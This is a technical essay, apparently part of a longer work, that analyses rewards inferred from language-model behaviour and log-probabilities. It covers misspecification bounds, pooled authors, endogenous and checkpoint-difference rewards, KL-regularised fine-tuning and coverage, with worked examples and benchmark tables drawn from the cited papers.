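*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if two rewards order all policies the same way and 1 if they order them in opposite ways. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that for any continuous model of behaviour, including noisy choice, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward by a distance of almost 1.

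When authors are nearly indifferent between two responses, writing one 50.1% of the time and the other 49.9%, a tiny change in their habits is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Considering only large rewards doesn't avoid this problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, with a tiny remainder that decides the ordering.

A small error in the discount factor can also do a lot of harm. Suppose an author discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per token, while the theory assumes no discounting. If we add 990 to the author's reward for reaching a particular unfinished text and subtract 1,000 from the reward for whichever token comes next, the two changes cancel for the author, so the writing stays the same. But without discounting, passing through that text now lowers the total reward by 10. If we make both changes a hundred times larger, it lowers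 the total by 1,000, which could outweigh everything else in the reward. Skalse and Abate show that the distance can reach about 0.5 this way, however close the two discount factors are.

They prove the same for errors about how actions change the state. A language model can't take back a token, but a human author can delete a sentence and start again, so the token decision process misdescribes how people write. Treating the finished text as a single choice avoids this difficulty and the one about discounting, but gives up rewards for individual tokens.

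These are worst-case results, so a model of behaviour counts as fragile if there is even one bad pair of rewards, even if almost every other pair is fine. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that restricting the possible rewards, for instance to simple ones, might rule out the bad cases.

### The optimistic reply

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions are continuous, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead to a very wrong inferred reward. They think such cases are unlikely in practice, because their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the dataset, and there is no reason to expect real biases to do that.

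Their positive result concerns a reward with parameters θ:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here π* is the person's real behaviour, π̃ is the assumed model of that behaviour, and θ* and θ̃ are the true and inferred reward parameters. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve as the parameters change. If c is positive, a better model of people gives a tighter bound on the error in the inferred reward.

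Hong and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. In every case, when the model of behaviour had small errors, so did the inferred reward.

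This is encouraging for robotics, but it is weak evidence about rewards read from a language model. In each experiment, only one number in the reward was unknown, such as the position of the landing pad. The reward α log π has a separate value for every response, so with α = 1, c is at most the second-smallest probability of any response to the prompt. Most strings of tokens have probabilities very close to zero, so 2/c is extremely large and the bound is useless.

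The two groups also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be close by Hong and colleagues' measure and still rank policies in opposite orders, as a tiny reward and its negative do. If authors are nearly indifferent because little is at stake, Hong and colleagues' measure seems fairer. But authors might write a safe dose and a dangerous dose of a drug almost equally often because many of them are confused, even though they strongly prefer one to the other. In that case, it is crucial to identify which dose they prefer.

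*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors that shrank as the models improved. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead, and ran into serious practical difficulties. Next-token training includes no model of these biases, so a reward read directly from the logits doesn't benefit from this work.

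### Authors who want different things

A corpus has millions of authors, and they don't all want the same thing. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a political dispute. Response L favours the left, R favours the right, and N is neutral. Half the authors write L, R and N with probabilities 0.80, 0.01 and 0.19, and the other half with probabilities 0.01, 0.80 and 0.19. Every author is a perfect noisy chooser with α = 1. A model that copies the pooled text gives the following:

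| | L | R | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the first group | −0.22 | −4.61 | −1.66 |
| Reward of the second group | −4.61 | −0.22 | −1.66 |
| Average of the two rewards | −2.41 | −2.41 | −1.66 |
| Probability in the pooled text | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.19 |
| Reward read from the pooled model | −0.90 | −0.90 | −1.66 |

N is the best response by the average of the two rewards and the worst by the pooled model's reward. An author who wanted what the groups want on average would write N about 52% of the time. The noisy-choice model describes each author here exactly and fails only when we apply it to all of them together.

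Averaging assumes that a unit of reward means the same to both groups. If one group is simply more erratic, its temperature α is higher and its rewards should count for more. N still ranks first unless one group's α is more than about twice the other's.

The model may also infer which group the author belongs to. If the text so far contains an earlier summary by the same author, and it was an L, the author is almost certainly from the first group. For a similar dispute later in the text, a perfect model then gives L a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.405. The reward for L rises from −0.90 to −0.24, although nobody's wishes have changed, because the reward depends partly on which author the model expects.

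Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the same problem in preference data, where they call the unobserved differences between people "hidden context". They proved that a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, which is how often each response wins against the alternatives on average. In this example, the first group prefers N to L 19% of the time and the second group does so 95% of the time, so N wins 57% of the pooled comparisons with L, and it beats R equally often. Comparisons rank N first, whereas the written text ranks it last. When an author writes L, the text doesn't show that N was a close second choice, but a comparison between N and R does.

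Borda counts can also favor the response with the lower average reward. If 90% of people prefer one response by 1 point and 10% prefer the other by 20 points, the first wins about 66% of comparisons, even though the second's average reward is 1.1 points higher. This happens because the probability of choosing a response can't exceed 100%, however strong the preference.

Pooling can also help. Suppose three authors each know the answers to two of three questions, and each is wrong about a different one. A model that copies them perfectly is right two-thirds of the time, as they are. If it always gives its most likely answer, it is right every time. *Transcendence* (2024) describes sampling at a low temperature as a majority vote among the experts who wrote the training data. It proves that a model sampling at some temperature below 1 outperforms every expert if and only if always choosing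 the most likely response does.

The vote helps when authors want the same thing and make different mistakes. If two of the three authors shared a misconception, the model would always repeat it. In the political example, where the authors' goals differ, the same change that cancels out scattered errors also makes the model less likely to give N, the compromise that both groups could accept. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 cuts the share of N from 19% to 10%, and always choosing the most likely response eliminates it.

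### Demonstrations written by models

The authors discussed so far have been people, who write most pretraining text. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) note that SFT data may come from human experts or stronger language models. ChatGPT wrote the conversations in UltraChat, which Wang and colleagues used to test whether logits behave like values. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in Open-Orca, from which Li, Vu and colleagues took 100,000 examples for the experiments in *Beyond Imitation*.

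OpenAI had already trained these models on a reward, so here the theory of noisy choice has a literal basis. If the training succeeded fully, the teacher's policy π_T maximises the KL-regularised objective, with r as the score from its reward model and the teacher before reinforcement learning, π_0, as the reference model. A student that copies π_T perfectly then has

log π_T(y|x) = r(x,y)/β + log π_0(y|x) − log Z(x)

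The student therefore learns the teacher's reward mixed with the teacher's earlier habits. Suppose π_0 gives the earlier responses A (correct and blunt), B (wrong) and C (correct and wordy) their usual probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 2 because raters like long answers. With β = 1, the teacher writes them about 17%, 15% and 68% of the time. In the student's log-probabilities, A is only 0.08 higher than B, although the reward model scored A 1 higher.

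Dividing by π_0 would recover the scores exactly, but the student's developers usually have only the student's own starting model. If that model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the implicit reward log(π/π_ref) puts A ahead of B by 0.08 and C ahead of B by 2.18. The student's reward then appears to depend on length and hardly at all on correctness, although the teacher's reward model scored both.

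The reward began with the people who compared responses for OpenAI, following the company's instructions. OpenAI's reward model then generalised from their choices, and the makers of each dataset chose the prompts and filtered the answers. The Bradley–Terry assumption about the raters is the noisy-choice model with two options. If raters regularly prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, the reward model learns this as a preference, the teacher's answers reflect it, and the student is trained to imitate those answers.

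Model-written demonstrations also complicate the evidence about extracted rewards. If a reward extracted from a model trained on Open-Orca agrees with human judgements of quality, the agreement could come from the human comparisons used to train GPT-4, so it wouldn't show that ordinary writers are noisy choosers or that next-token training produces a good reward from any text. A cleaner test would use a base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common.

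## Evidence from rewards read out of models

Every language model has an implicit reward, so computing one proves nothing by itself. Experiments can test whether the reward is good. A good reward should rank unseen responses as people or an answer-checking program would, and training on it should improve a model on some other measure. Both kinds of result need controls, because people's judgements may have entered the model earlier in its training, and almost any further training changes a model's test scores.

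### Ranking pairs of responses

Li and colleagues computed their endogenous reward from the logits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs better responses with worse ones. The reward ranks a pair correctly if it gives the better response a higher total, so guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, they listed four reward models trained in the usual way and tried three ways of prompting the same Qwen model to act as a judge. The best of these was to ask the model whether a response is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the score.

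| Accuracy on RM-Bench (%) | Best trained reward model listed | Best prompted judge | Endogenous reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 69.5 | 60.1 | 84.7 |
| Mathematics | 60.6 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| Code | 54.5 | 36.8 | 53.2 |
| Safety | 95.7 | 86.4 | 91.2 |
| Easy pairs | 89.0 | 70.7 | 86.9 |
| Normal pairs | 74.7 | 65.3 | 74.4 |
| Hard pairs | 46.6 | 57.8 | 49.4 |
| Average | 70.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |

The endogenous reward needed no preference data of its own, and it did as well overall as the best trained model on the list. Its overall score of 70.2 is the average over the three levels of difficulty. Averaged over the four subjects instead, it scores 71.5 and the trained model scores 70.1.

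Most of this success comes from chat, where the endogenous reward scored 13.5 points higher than the next best model. In mathematics and code, where a response is either right or wrong, it did only a little better than guessing. It did no better than guessing on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style. The prompted judge, which uses the same network, got 57.8% of these pairs right, so asking Qwen for a verdict works better than adding up its log-probabilities when style and correctness conflict.

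Li and colleagues conclude that a good reward is latent in any model trained on next tokens. But they tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained, partly on preference comparisons, and that training could account for the accuracy on chat. Running the same test on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B would help show whether the accuracy comes from next-token training or from post-training.

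The reward also changes with the prompt. Li and colleagues used a dataset in which the preferred response depends on the field it is meant for, and put a description of one of four fields before each question. The reward favored the preferred academic response 77% of the time with the description for academic work, but only 30% of the time with the one for entertainment. They present this as a strength, since a user can change the reward by rewriting an instruction. This dependence on the prompt also means that a model doesn't have a single reward that could be an accurate or inaccurate measure of quality in general.

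### The reward in the experiments

Li and colleagues tested a different reward from the one in their theorems. On RM-Bench, they multiplied each token's reward by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks by 7% per token until it reaches 0.03, where it stays. In a 500-token response, the first 49 tokens carry about half of the total weight. They say they weighted earlier tokens more heavily because those tokens influence later ones.

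The weights also help by reducing the effect of length on the score. Log-probabilities are never positive, so without weights a longer response nearly always has a lower total. If the average token has a log-probability of −0.5, a response of 100 tokens scores −50 and one of 500 tokens scores −250. In some of their other experiments, Li and colleagues used weights that shrink by 5% per token and have no lower limit. With those weights, both responses score about −10.

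The weights also undo the cancellation that makes the endogenous reward of a whole response equal α log π plus a constant. The V terms of neighbouring tokens now have different weights, so they leave the V of the prompt minus roughly a weighted average of V over the early part of the response. Li and colleagues compute V as the log-sum-exp of the logits, but next-token training doesn't determine the logits' overall level. If we added 5 to every logit after each unfinished part of one response, that response's score would fall by about 5, but no probability would change. The accuracy figures therefore depend on the network's logits as well as its probabilities.

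### Training a model on its own likelihood

Leaving the weights aside, suppose we train a model π_0 on its own endogenous reward, α log π_0(y|x). As before, an entropy bonus at temperature α would leave the model unchanged, and with no bonus or penalty it would always give its likeliest response. With a KL penalty for leaving π_0, the closed-form solution for the KL-regularised objective gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp(α log π_0(y|x)/β) = π_0(y|x)^(1+α/β)

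The exponent is always greater than 1, so training shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones. When α = β, we square the probabilities and rescale them. In the A/B/C example, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.11, 0.66 and 0.24. The wrong answer, B, was already the most common response, and training makes it even more common.

If the most likely response had been correct, the same training would have made the model more accurate. As β shrinks, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely response is correct. So this training can help a model whose most likely response is usually correct but which often samples a different one. Sampling at a lower temperature has a similar effect and requires no training, which makes it a natural control for these experiments.

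Li and colleagues make a stronger claim in Theorem 2, their proof that reinforcement learning gives a better error bound. For a soft-optimal expert, true token rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of H tokens, they bound how far each policy's expected return falls short of the expert's:

base model: at most (√2/2) H(H + 1)ε

after reinforcement learning without an entropy bonus: at most 2αHε

Here ε is again the model's largest error in any token's log-probability. One step in the proof of the first bound omits a square root, but the bound still holds because ε limits the relevant distance directly. The first bound grows with the square of the length, while the second grows linearly. Li and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning removes the compounding errors of imitation.

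A lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a better policy, though. Suppose the expert writes A 51% of the time and B 49%, while the model does the reverse. With α = 1, the true reward for A is 0.04 higher than for B. The model's expected reward is only 0.0008 below the expert's. Reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward makes the model write B every time, which increases the shortfall to 0.02. Both shortfalls are within the theorem's bounds, so training can make a model worse without contradicting the theorem.

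If the model copies this expert perfectly, ε is zero and there are no errors to compound, yet reinforcement learning still raises the expected reward by 0.02. Compounding errors therefore don't explain the improvement either. The reward rises because the new policy always writes A, whereas the expert gave up some reward for variety.

### The likeliest response

The theorem also depends on the worst-case error ε being small, but next-token training reduces the average error on text that people wrote. A model can have a very low average error and still greatly overestimate the probability of some response that people almost never write. Reinforcement learning on log-probabilities favours such responses.

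Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find a neural translation model's most likely output for every sentence in an English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, the most likely output was an empty translation.

This can happen in a model that translates well. If a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. If the model also has a 0.001 probability of stopping before the first word, the empty translation is more likely than the good one. Sampling from the model would produce an empty translation about once in a thousand attempts, but the policy in Theorem 2 would produce it every time.

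Suppose human translators leave one sentence in a million blank and the model leaves one in a thousand blank. Then ε is at least log 1,000, or 6.9, although the mistake adds only about 0.001 to the model's average loss per sentence. When α = 1, the theorem's bound on the new policy's shortfall is at least 13.8H, which is uninformative because no return can exceed H.

Dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens removes the advantage of short responses but can favor repetitive text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2020) found that searching for highly probable continuations produced bland and repetitive text, while people regularly choose words to which a language model assigns low probability. It also found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. A text that repeats itself for long enough therefore has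 an average log-probability close to zero, the highest possible value.

### Gains in mathematics

Li and colleagues also trained a model on its own endogenous reward. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with problems from the MATH dataset and a KL coefficient of 0.01. Scores rose on all five tests:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
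| AMC | 42.3 | 49.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Minerva | 12.1 | 22.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| Average | 33.0 | 38.8 |

The reward probably doesn't recognise correct answers. In this experiment the weights shrank by 5% per token without a lower limit, so the first 14 tokens of a long solution carry half of the weight and the first 59 carry 95%. A final answer at token 500 has a weight of about 8 trillionths. The reward depends almost entirely on the start of a solution, which often restates the problem.

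Better beginnings could still lead to better answers, for instance if they commit the model to a more reliable method. Li and colleagues show a model's attempts at one problem before and after training. The original model wrote Python code, made up the output and ended without an answer. The trained model factored the polynomial and found the solution in a few lines.

Qwen's mathematical models also improve with rewards that contain no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, by 24.1 when they rewarded wrong ones, and by 21.4 when they gave rewards at random. Models from the Llama and OLMo families often gained nothing from the uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues concluded that training had brought out habits the Qwen models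 already had, especially reasoning in code.

The endogenous reward raised the score on the same test by 4.4 points. The two experiments used different prompts and starting scores, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Also, in the printed example, the trained model moved away from code. But a random reward can improve this model's score on this test, so one would have to repeat the training with random rewards and everything else unchanged to find out what the endogenous reward contributes.

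Results from a second model family suggest that the size of the gain depends on the model. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on worked solutions, then trained each with a reward computed from its own log-probabilities. The Qwen model's average over six mathematics tests rose from 44.1 to 48.9, while the Llama model's rose only from 30.9 to 31.9 and its score on Minerva fell. The method also adds a reference solution from the dataset to each group of responses it compares, so the gains may not come from the model's own reward alone.

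### Open-ended writing

Wang, Hou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether such rewards also work for essays and stories, where no program can check the answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 writing samples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 10,000 prompts. The reward was the average log-probability per token under the fine-tuned model. Other language models graded the results.

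Scores rose on eight of nine measures compared with SFT alone. On open-ended questions, for example, the score rose from 73.7 to 79.0, but on longer creative texts it fell from 85.8 to 84.7. The model's entropy also dropped, and its writing became more formulaic and less varied. Wang, Hou and colleagues call this triviality bias.

They explain it with a short proof that a deterministic policy earns the most reward. The proof is correct, but it applies to any reward that stays fixed during training, including a perfect measure of literary quality. The problem with log-probability is that it favours the token to which the model already assigns the highest probability.

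Wang, Hou and colleagues tested this more directly on individual sentences. Three language models acted as judges and picked out the exceptionally good sentences in 10,000 texts. The average log-probability per token was −1.11 in these sentences and −1.08 in the others, so the reward was slightly higher for ordinary writing. When the researchers selected the same number of sentences from each text by highest reward, they found only 20.7% of the judges' choices.

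Their remedy adds a second term to the reward for each token:

log π_s + k(1 − π_s)^λ log(π_s/π_b)

Here π_b is the model before fine-tuning on good writing, π_s is the model afterwards, and k and λ are positive constants. The new term adds reward for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, except where π_s gives them a probability close to 1. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a common word from 0.8 to 0.9, and of a more distinctive word elsewhere from 0.05 to 0.2. The common word scores 1.50 higher than the distinctive one by log-probability alone. Adding the new term, with k and λ both equal to 1, reduces the difference to 0.41.

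With this reward, the share of the judges' sentences recovered rose to 35.8%, and all nine scores were higher than with log-probability alone. But when Wang, Hou and colleagues trained on the new term by itself, all nine scores were lower than the SFT model's. Log-probability seems to help, perhaps by keeping the text coherent, even though it is a poor guide to which sentences are good.

### The difference between two checkpoints

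The token rewards in *Beyond Imitation* are also differences between log-probabilities. Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the Open-Orca examples and saved a copy of each model halfway through. The reward for a token is

log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

where π_half is the half-trained copy. They then trained each SFT model on this reward with REINFORCE, using the same prompts, and called the method Dense-Path REINFORCE. GPT-4o compared the results with the SFT model's responses on three sets of prompts. In the table, a win rate of 50% means no improvement over SFT, and each cell gives the results for AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA in that order.

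| Base model | Full method (%) | Same reward, given once at the end (%) | Without the half-trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6, 62.5, 62.7 | 57.9, 60.3, 60.8 | 49.8, 46.4, 46.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3, 55.2, 59.8 | 55.9, 54.6, 54.0 | 46.6, 44.9, 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0, 60.7, 59.3 | 46.6, 49.8, 47.3 | 44.5, 40.3, 42.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7, 58.9, 66.8 | 65.6, 58.0, 64.5 | 50.6, 48.1, 48.8 |

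The full method beat SFT every time. The last column gives the results of training on log π_SFT alone, the reward for which the SFT model is soft-optimal. This made the model worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute this to length bias. Each additional token lowers the total log-probability, so the model learns to stop early. Subtracting the log-probability under the half-trained model largely cancels this effect, because both models give long responses low probabilities.

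The cancellation isn't exact. On responses sampled from the SFT model, the average reward per token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer responses tend to get slightly more total reward. Language models used as judges often pick longer answers, so this bias toward length could account for some of the wins.

The half-trained model also changes what the reward means. With a KL penalty for leaving the SFT model, the optimal policy is

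π(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) (π_SFT(y|x)/π_half(y|x))^(1/β)

This continues the change from the second half of fine-tuning. Suppose the half-trained model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the SFT model gives them the usual 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With β = 1, the new policy gives them 0.33, 0.30 and 0.37. The probability of the wrong answer B falls because it was already falling during fine-tuning, whereas training on the SFT model's own likelihood would have raised it to 0.66.

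This explanation requires only that the second half of fine-tuning improved the model, not that the people or models that wrote the examples were soft-optimal. If the model had started to overfit, the same method would make the overfitting worse.

In practice, Li, Vu and colleagues found that a checkpoint from about halfway through training worked best. Earlier checkpoints gave large, noisy rewards, and with later ones the two models were too similar for the difference to be informative.

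They also found that discounting later tokens reduced the win rate, whereas the other Li and colleagues used discounting throughout. The difference may arise because discounting helps limit length bias when the reward is a plain log-probability. Once the half-trained model has corrected that bias, discounting would mostly discard information about the end of the response.

Including the V terms in the token rewards lowered the win rates by 1.8 to 8.9 points, with the largest drop for Mistral. In theory, including them makes no difference on average, but the drop fits the explanation by Li, Vu and colleagues that these terms make the returns noisier.

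One example of the token rewards uses a problem about a worker who earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime. Changing "1.2" to "2.2" in a correct solution gave the first digit of the wrong number a low reward and hardly changed the rewards of most other tokens. This is encouraging, but it is a single example, and other ways of dividing the same total reward among the tokens would fit the model equally well.

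*Beyond Imitation* also proves that if training raises the expected extracted return by m, the true return rises by at least m minus 2H times the largest error in any token's reward, where H is the response length in tokens. For responses of 500 tokens and a gain of 5, this guarantees an improvement only if the error in every token's reward is below 0.005. The experiments are much better evidence than this bound, but the judge was an OpenAI model, and OpenAI models also wrote the Open-Orca answers, so some of the improvement may consist of writing even more like OpenAI's models.

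### Different words for the same answer

Log-probability is computed for an exact string of tokens, but people usually care about what a response means. Suppose a model gives a correct explanation 60% of the time, divided equally among 100 wordings, and a wrong one 5% of the time, always in the same words. Each correct wording has a probability of 0.6%, so at α = 1 the reward for the wrong explanation is 2.1 higher than the reward for any correct wording.

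Training on preferences doesn't remove this dependence on wording. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit one uses β log(π/π_ref) as the score, as in DPO. Both can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss, yet earlier studies found that implicit reward models are often worse at ranking new responses.

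Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to produce them. This contradicts a popular explanation, which was that implicit reward models have the harder job because they must learn to do both. The reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed. Raising the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to one in a hundred million increases the answer's reward by 2.3β, but the model will still almost never write it.

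They confirmed this with the puzzle of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. After training, the explicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones on new graphs 98.0% of the time. The implicit one did so 99.3% of the time but didn't produce any correct routes.

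Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how the two models learn. In an explicit reward model, raising the reward of one response also tends to raise the rewards of responses with similar internal representations, which paraphrases often have. In an implicit reward model, the effect depends much more on the particular tokens, so raising the reward of one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it.

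To test this, they trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference comparisons. The explicit models were usually more accurate on new responses from the same dataset, and on paraphrased or translated versions of them. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which differed from the training data in subject, so an implicit reward can carry over to a new subject even if it is sensitive to changes in wording.

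### Recovering a known reward

In most of these experiments, nobody knows the true reward, so researchers compare the extracted one with benchmarks and judges. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) chose a case where the training goal was known. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from the behaviour of language models that RLHF had made less toxic. The best recovered reward agreed with the preference labels more than 80% of the time. New models trained on recovered rewards did as well as or better than the originals on toxicity tests.

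They also found that several different rewards could explain the same behaviour, as the theory predicts. Two conditions made it easier to recover a reward. The models had been trained on a reward with reinforcement learning, so it was reasonable to assume that their behaviour was close to optimal for some reward, and toxicity is often visible in single words. Recovering a reward for factual accuracy should be harder, since the same words can correctly answer one question and wrongly answer another.

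## What follows when the starting reward differs from the task reward

At the start of fine-tuning, a model is already soft-optimal for one reward, and its developers want it to do well on another. The KL-regularised objective combines the two, as its entropy-regularised form makes clear:

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = E[r] − β E[log π − log π_ref] = E[r + β log π_ref] + β H(π)

Here r is the task reward, and β log π_ref is the starting reward. The fully trained model is therefore soft-optimal at temperature β for their sum.

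A smaller β gives the starting reward less weight in the sum, but no positive β removes it. Korbak's Bayesian interpretation has the same consequence, since strong evidence can outweigh a prior without removing it.

Removing the starting reward would also be a bad idea, because it includes nearly everything the model has learned about writing. Suppose one in 10^400 strings of 100 tokens is an acceptable answer and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. A policy that was soft-optimal for the task reward alone would need β below about 0.0011 to write an acceptable string at least half the time.

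### Odds before and after training

For any two responses to the same prompt, the normalising factor cancels, which leaves

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (difference in task reward)/β

The odds here are the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. In the A/B/C example, the starting model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The task reward is 1 for the correct responses, A and C, and 0 for B. The table shows the optimal policy for several values of β. Its last column is for a different prompt, where only one response earns 1 and the starting model produces it with probability one in a million.

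| β | A | B (wrong) | C | Rare good response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.0000027 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.0000074 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.00005 | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.000000002 | 0.60 | 0.998 |

B falls below 1% only when β is under about 0.22. The odds of C against A stay at 3 to 2 for every β, because both are correct and the task reward doesn't depend on wordiness. The rare response starts with log-odds of −13.8, so it reaches 50% only when β falls to about 0.072, and 99% when β falls to about 0.054.

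The two rewards can differ by a constant for each prompt, or by potential-based shaping, without changing the optimal policy. If the task reward is a positive multiple of the starting reward, training only sharpens the distribution, as it does when a model trains on its own likelihood.

In the A/B/C example, the two rewards are highest for different responses, but the model often produces all three, so training only has to shift probability between them. The rare response is harder. According to the odds formula, a smaller β is enough to make it likely, but the formula describes the optimum, not how to reach it.

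### When good responses are too rare to find

A reinforcement learning algorithm usually learns only from responses that the model samples. If the model samples 64 responses to each prompt, a response with a probability of one in a million appears in about one batch in 15,600. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that with rewards of 0 and 1, the REINFORCE gradient estimate is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start either, because the policy still equals the reference model. The model therefore doesn't change until it samples a correct response, even if the optimal policy for β = 0.05 would produce that response 99.8% of the time.

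This is a problem of coverage, which is how readily a model generates the responses that a task rewards. Huang, Jiang and colleagues measure it by the expected number of samples needed to get an optimal response, averaged over prompts. The expected number is 2 for the A/B/C prompt and a million for the other prompt. Adding one prompt like the second to 999 like the first raises the average from 2 to about 1,002.

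Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a more detailed measure:

Cov_N(π‖π̂) = P[π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N], with y drawn from π

Here π is a policy that does the task well and π̂ is the model. The measure is the share of π's responses that π̂ produces at least N times less often than π does, so lower is better. For the rare response, the measure is 1 when N is at most a million and 0 when N is larger.

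This measure bounds the performance of Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. If Cov_M is at most ½ and N is at least 2M log(1/ε), the average reward falls short of the good policy's by at most Cov_M + ε. Conversely, for any N of at least 2, some task reward makes the shortfall at least half of Cov_2N. This second result describes the worst case, and a real task may be easier because it may also reward responses that the good policy never writes.

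A model that covers its training data also covers the correct responses in that data. Suppose the people who wrote the data gave a correct response 10% of the time, and the model has Cov_(N/10) = ε relative to the data. The error on the task at level N is then at most 10ε. This condition is much weaker than soft-optimality for correctness, because the writers can be wrong 90% of the time as long as the model also learns to produce the correct responses.

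Coverage usually improves as a model gets better at predicting text, but it can also get worse. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained small models to write out paths through graphs. The paths followed one rule for the class of graph that made up 90% of the fine-tuning examples, and the opposite rule for the class that made up the other 10%. The models couldn't learn to tell the two classes apart. The KL divergence from the data fell throughout training, while coverage improved and then got worse.

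A simplified version shows why. A model that can't tell the graphs apart has a loss of 0.69 if it uses each rule half the time, and 0.33 if it matches the 90–10 split. But then it follows the right rule on the less common graphs only a tenth of the time. Cov_5 is therefore 0 for the model with the higher loss and 0.1 for the one with the lower loss.

### Ways around poor coverage

A better sampling algorithm can't always avoid the need for many samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove this in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* for algorithms that can access a language model only by sampling from it. In the worst case, such an algorithm needs at least on the order of as many samples as the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any response. For the rare response, this factor is about a million at β = 0.05 but only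 2.7 at β = 1, because the optimal policy then hardly differs from the starting model.

The number of responses someone has to score can be much smaller. If the reward depends on d known features, an existing algorithm needs on the order of d²/ε² scores, regardless of coverage. Most of the effort goes into finding the responses worth scoring.

Feedback on parts of a response can greatly reduce the sampling needed to find a correct one. When a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right a quarter of the time, the whole solution is right about once in a million attempts. If a program can check each step, sampling 16 versions of each step and continuing from a correct one produces a complete solution 90% of the time, using 160 samples of single steps. Foster and colleagues prove a related result that relies on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses, but it requires further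 assumptions about how the model represents values.

The good response can also come from another source. Cohen and colleagues note that a hard programming problem can easily take thousands of attempts, and that standard methods discard the successful program after one small update. Their method can learn from any correct program, including one written by a person or found in an earlier training run.

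### Coverage can also get worse during training

A model that starts with good coverage can lose it during training. In a simple model with one logit per response, REINFORCE changes each logit in proportion to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.1, a second has reward 0.9 and probability 0.6, and a third has reward 0 and probability 0.3, so the average reward is 0.64. For a small learning rate η, the logit of the best response rises by 0.036η and that of the second by 0.156η. The second logit rises so much more that the probability of the best response falls, even though the average reward increases.

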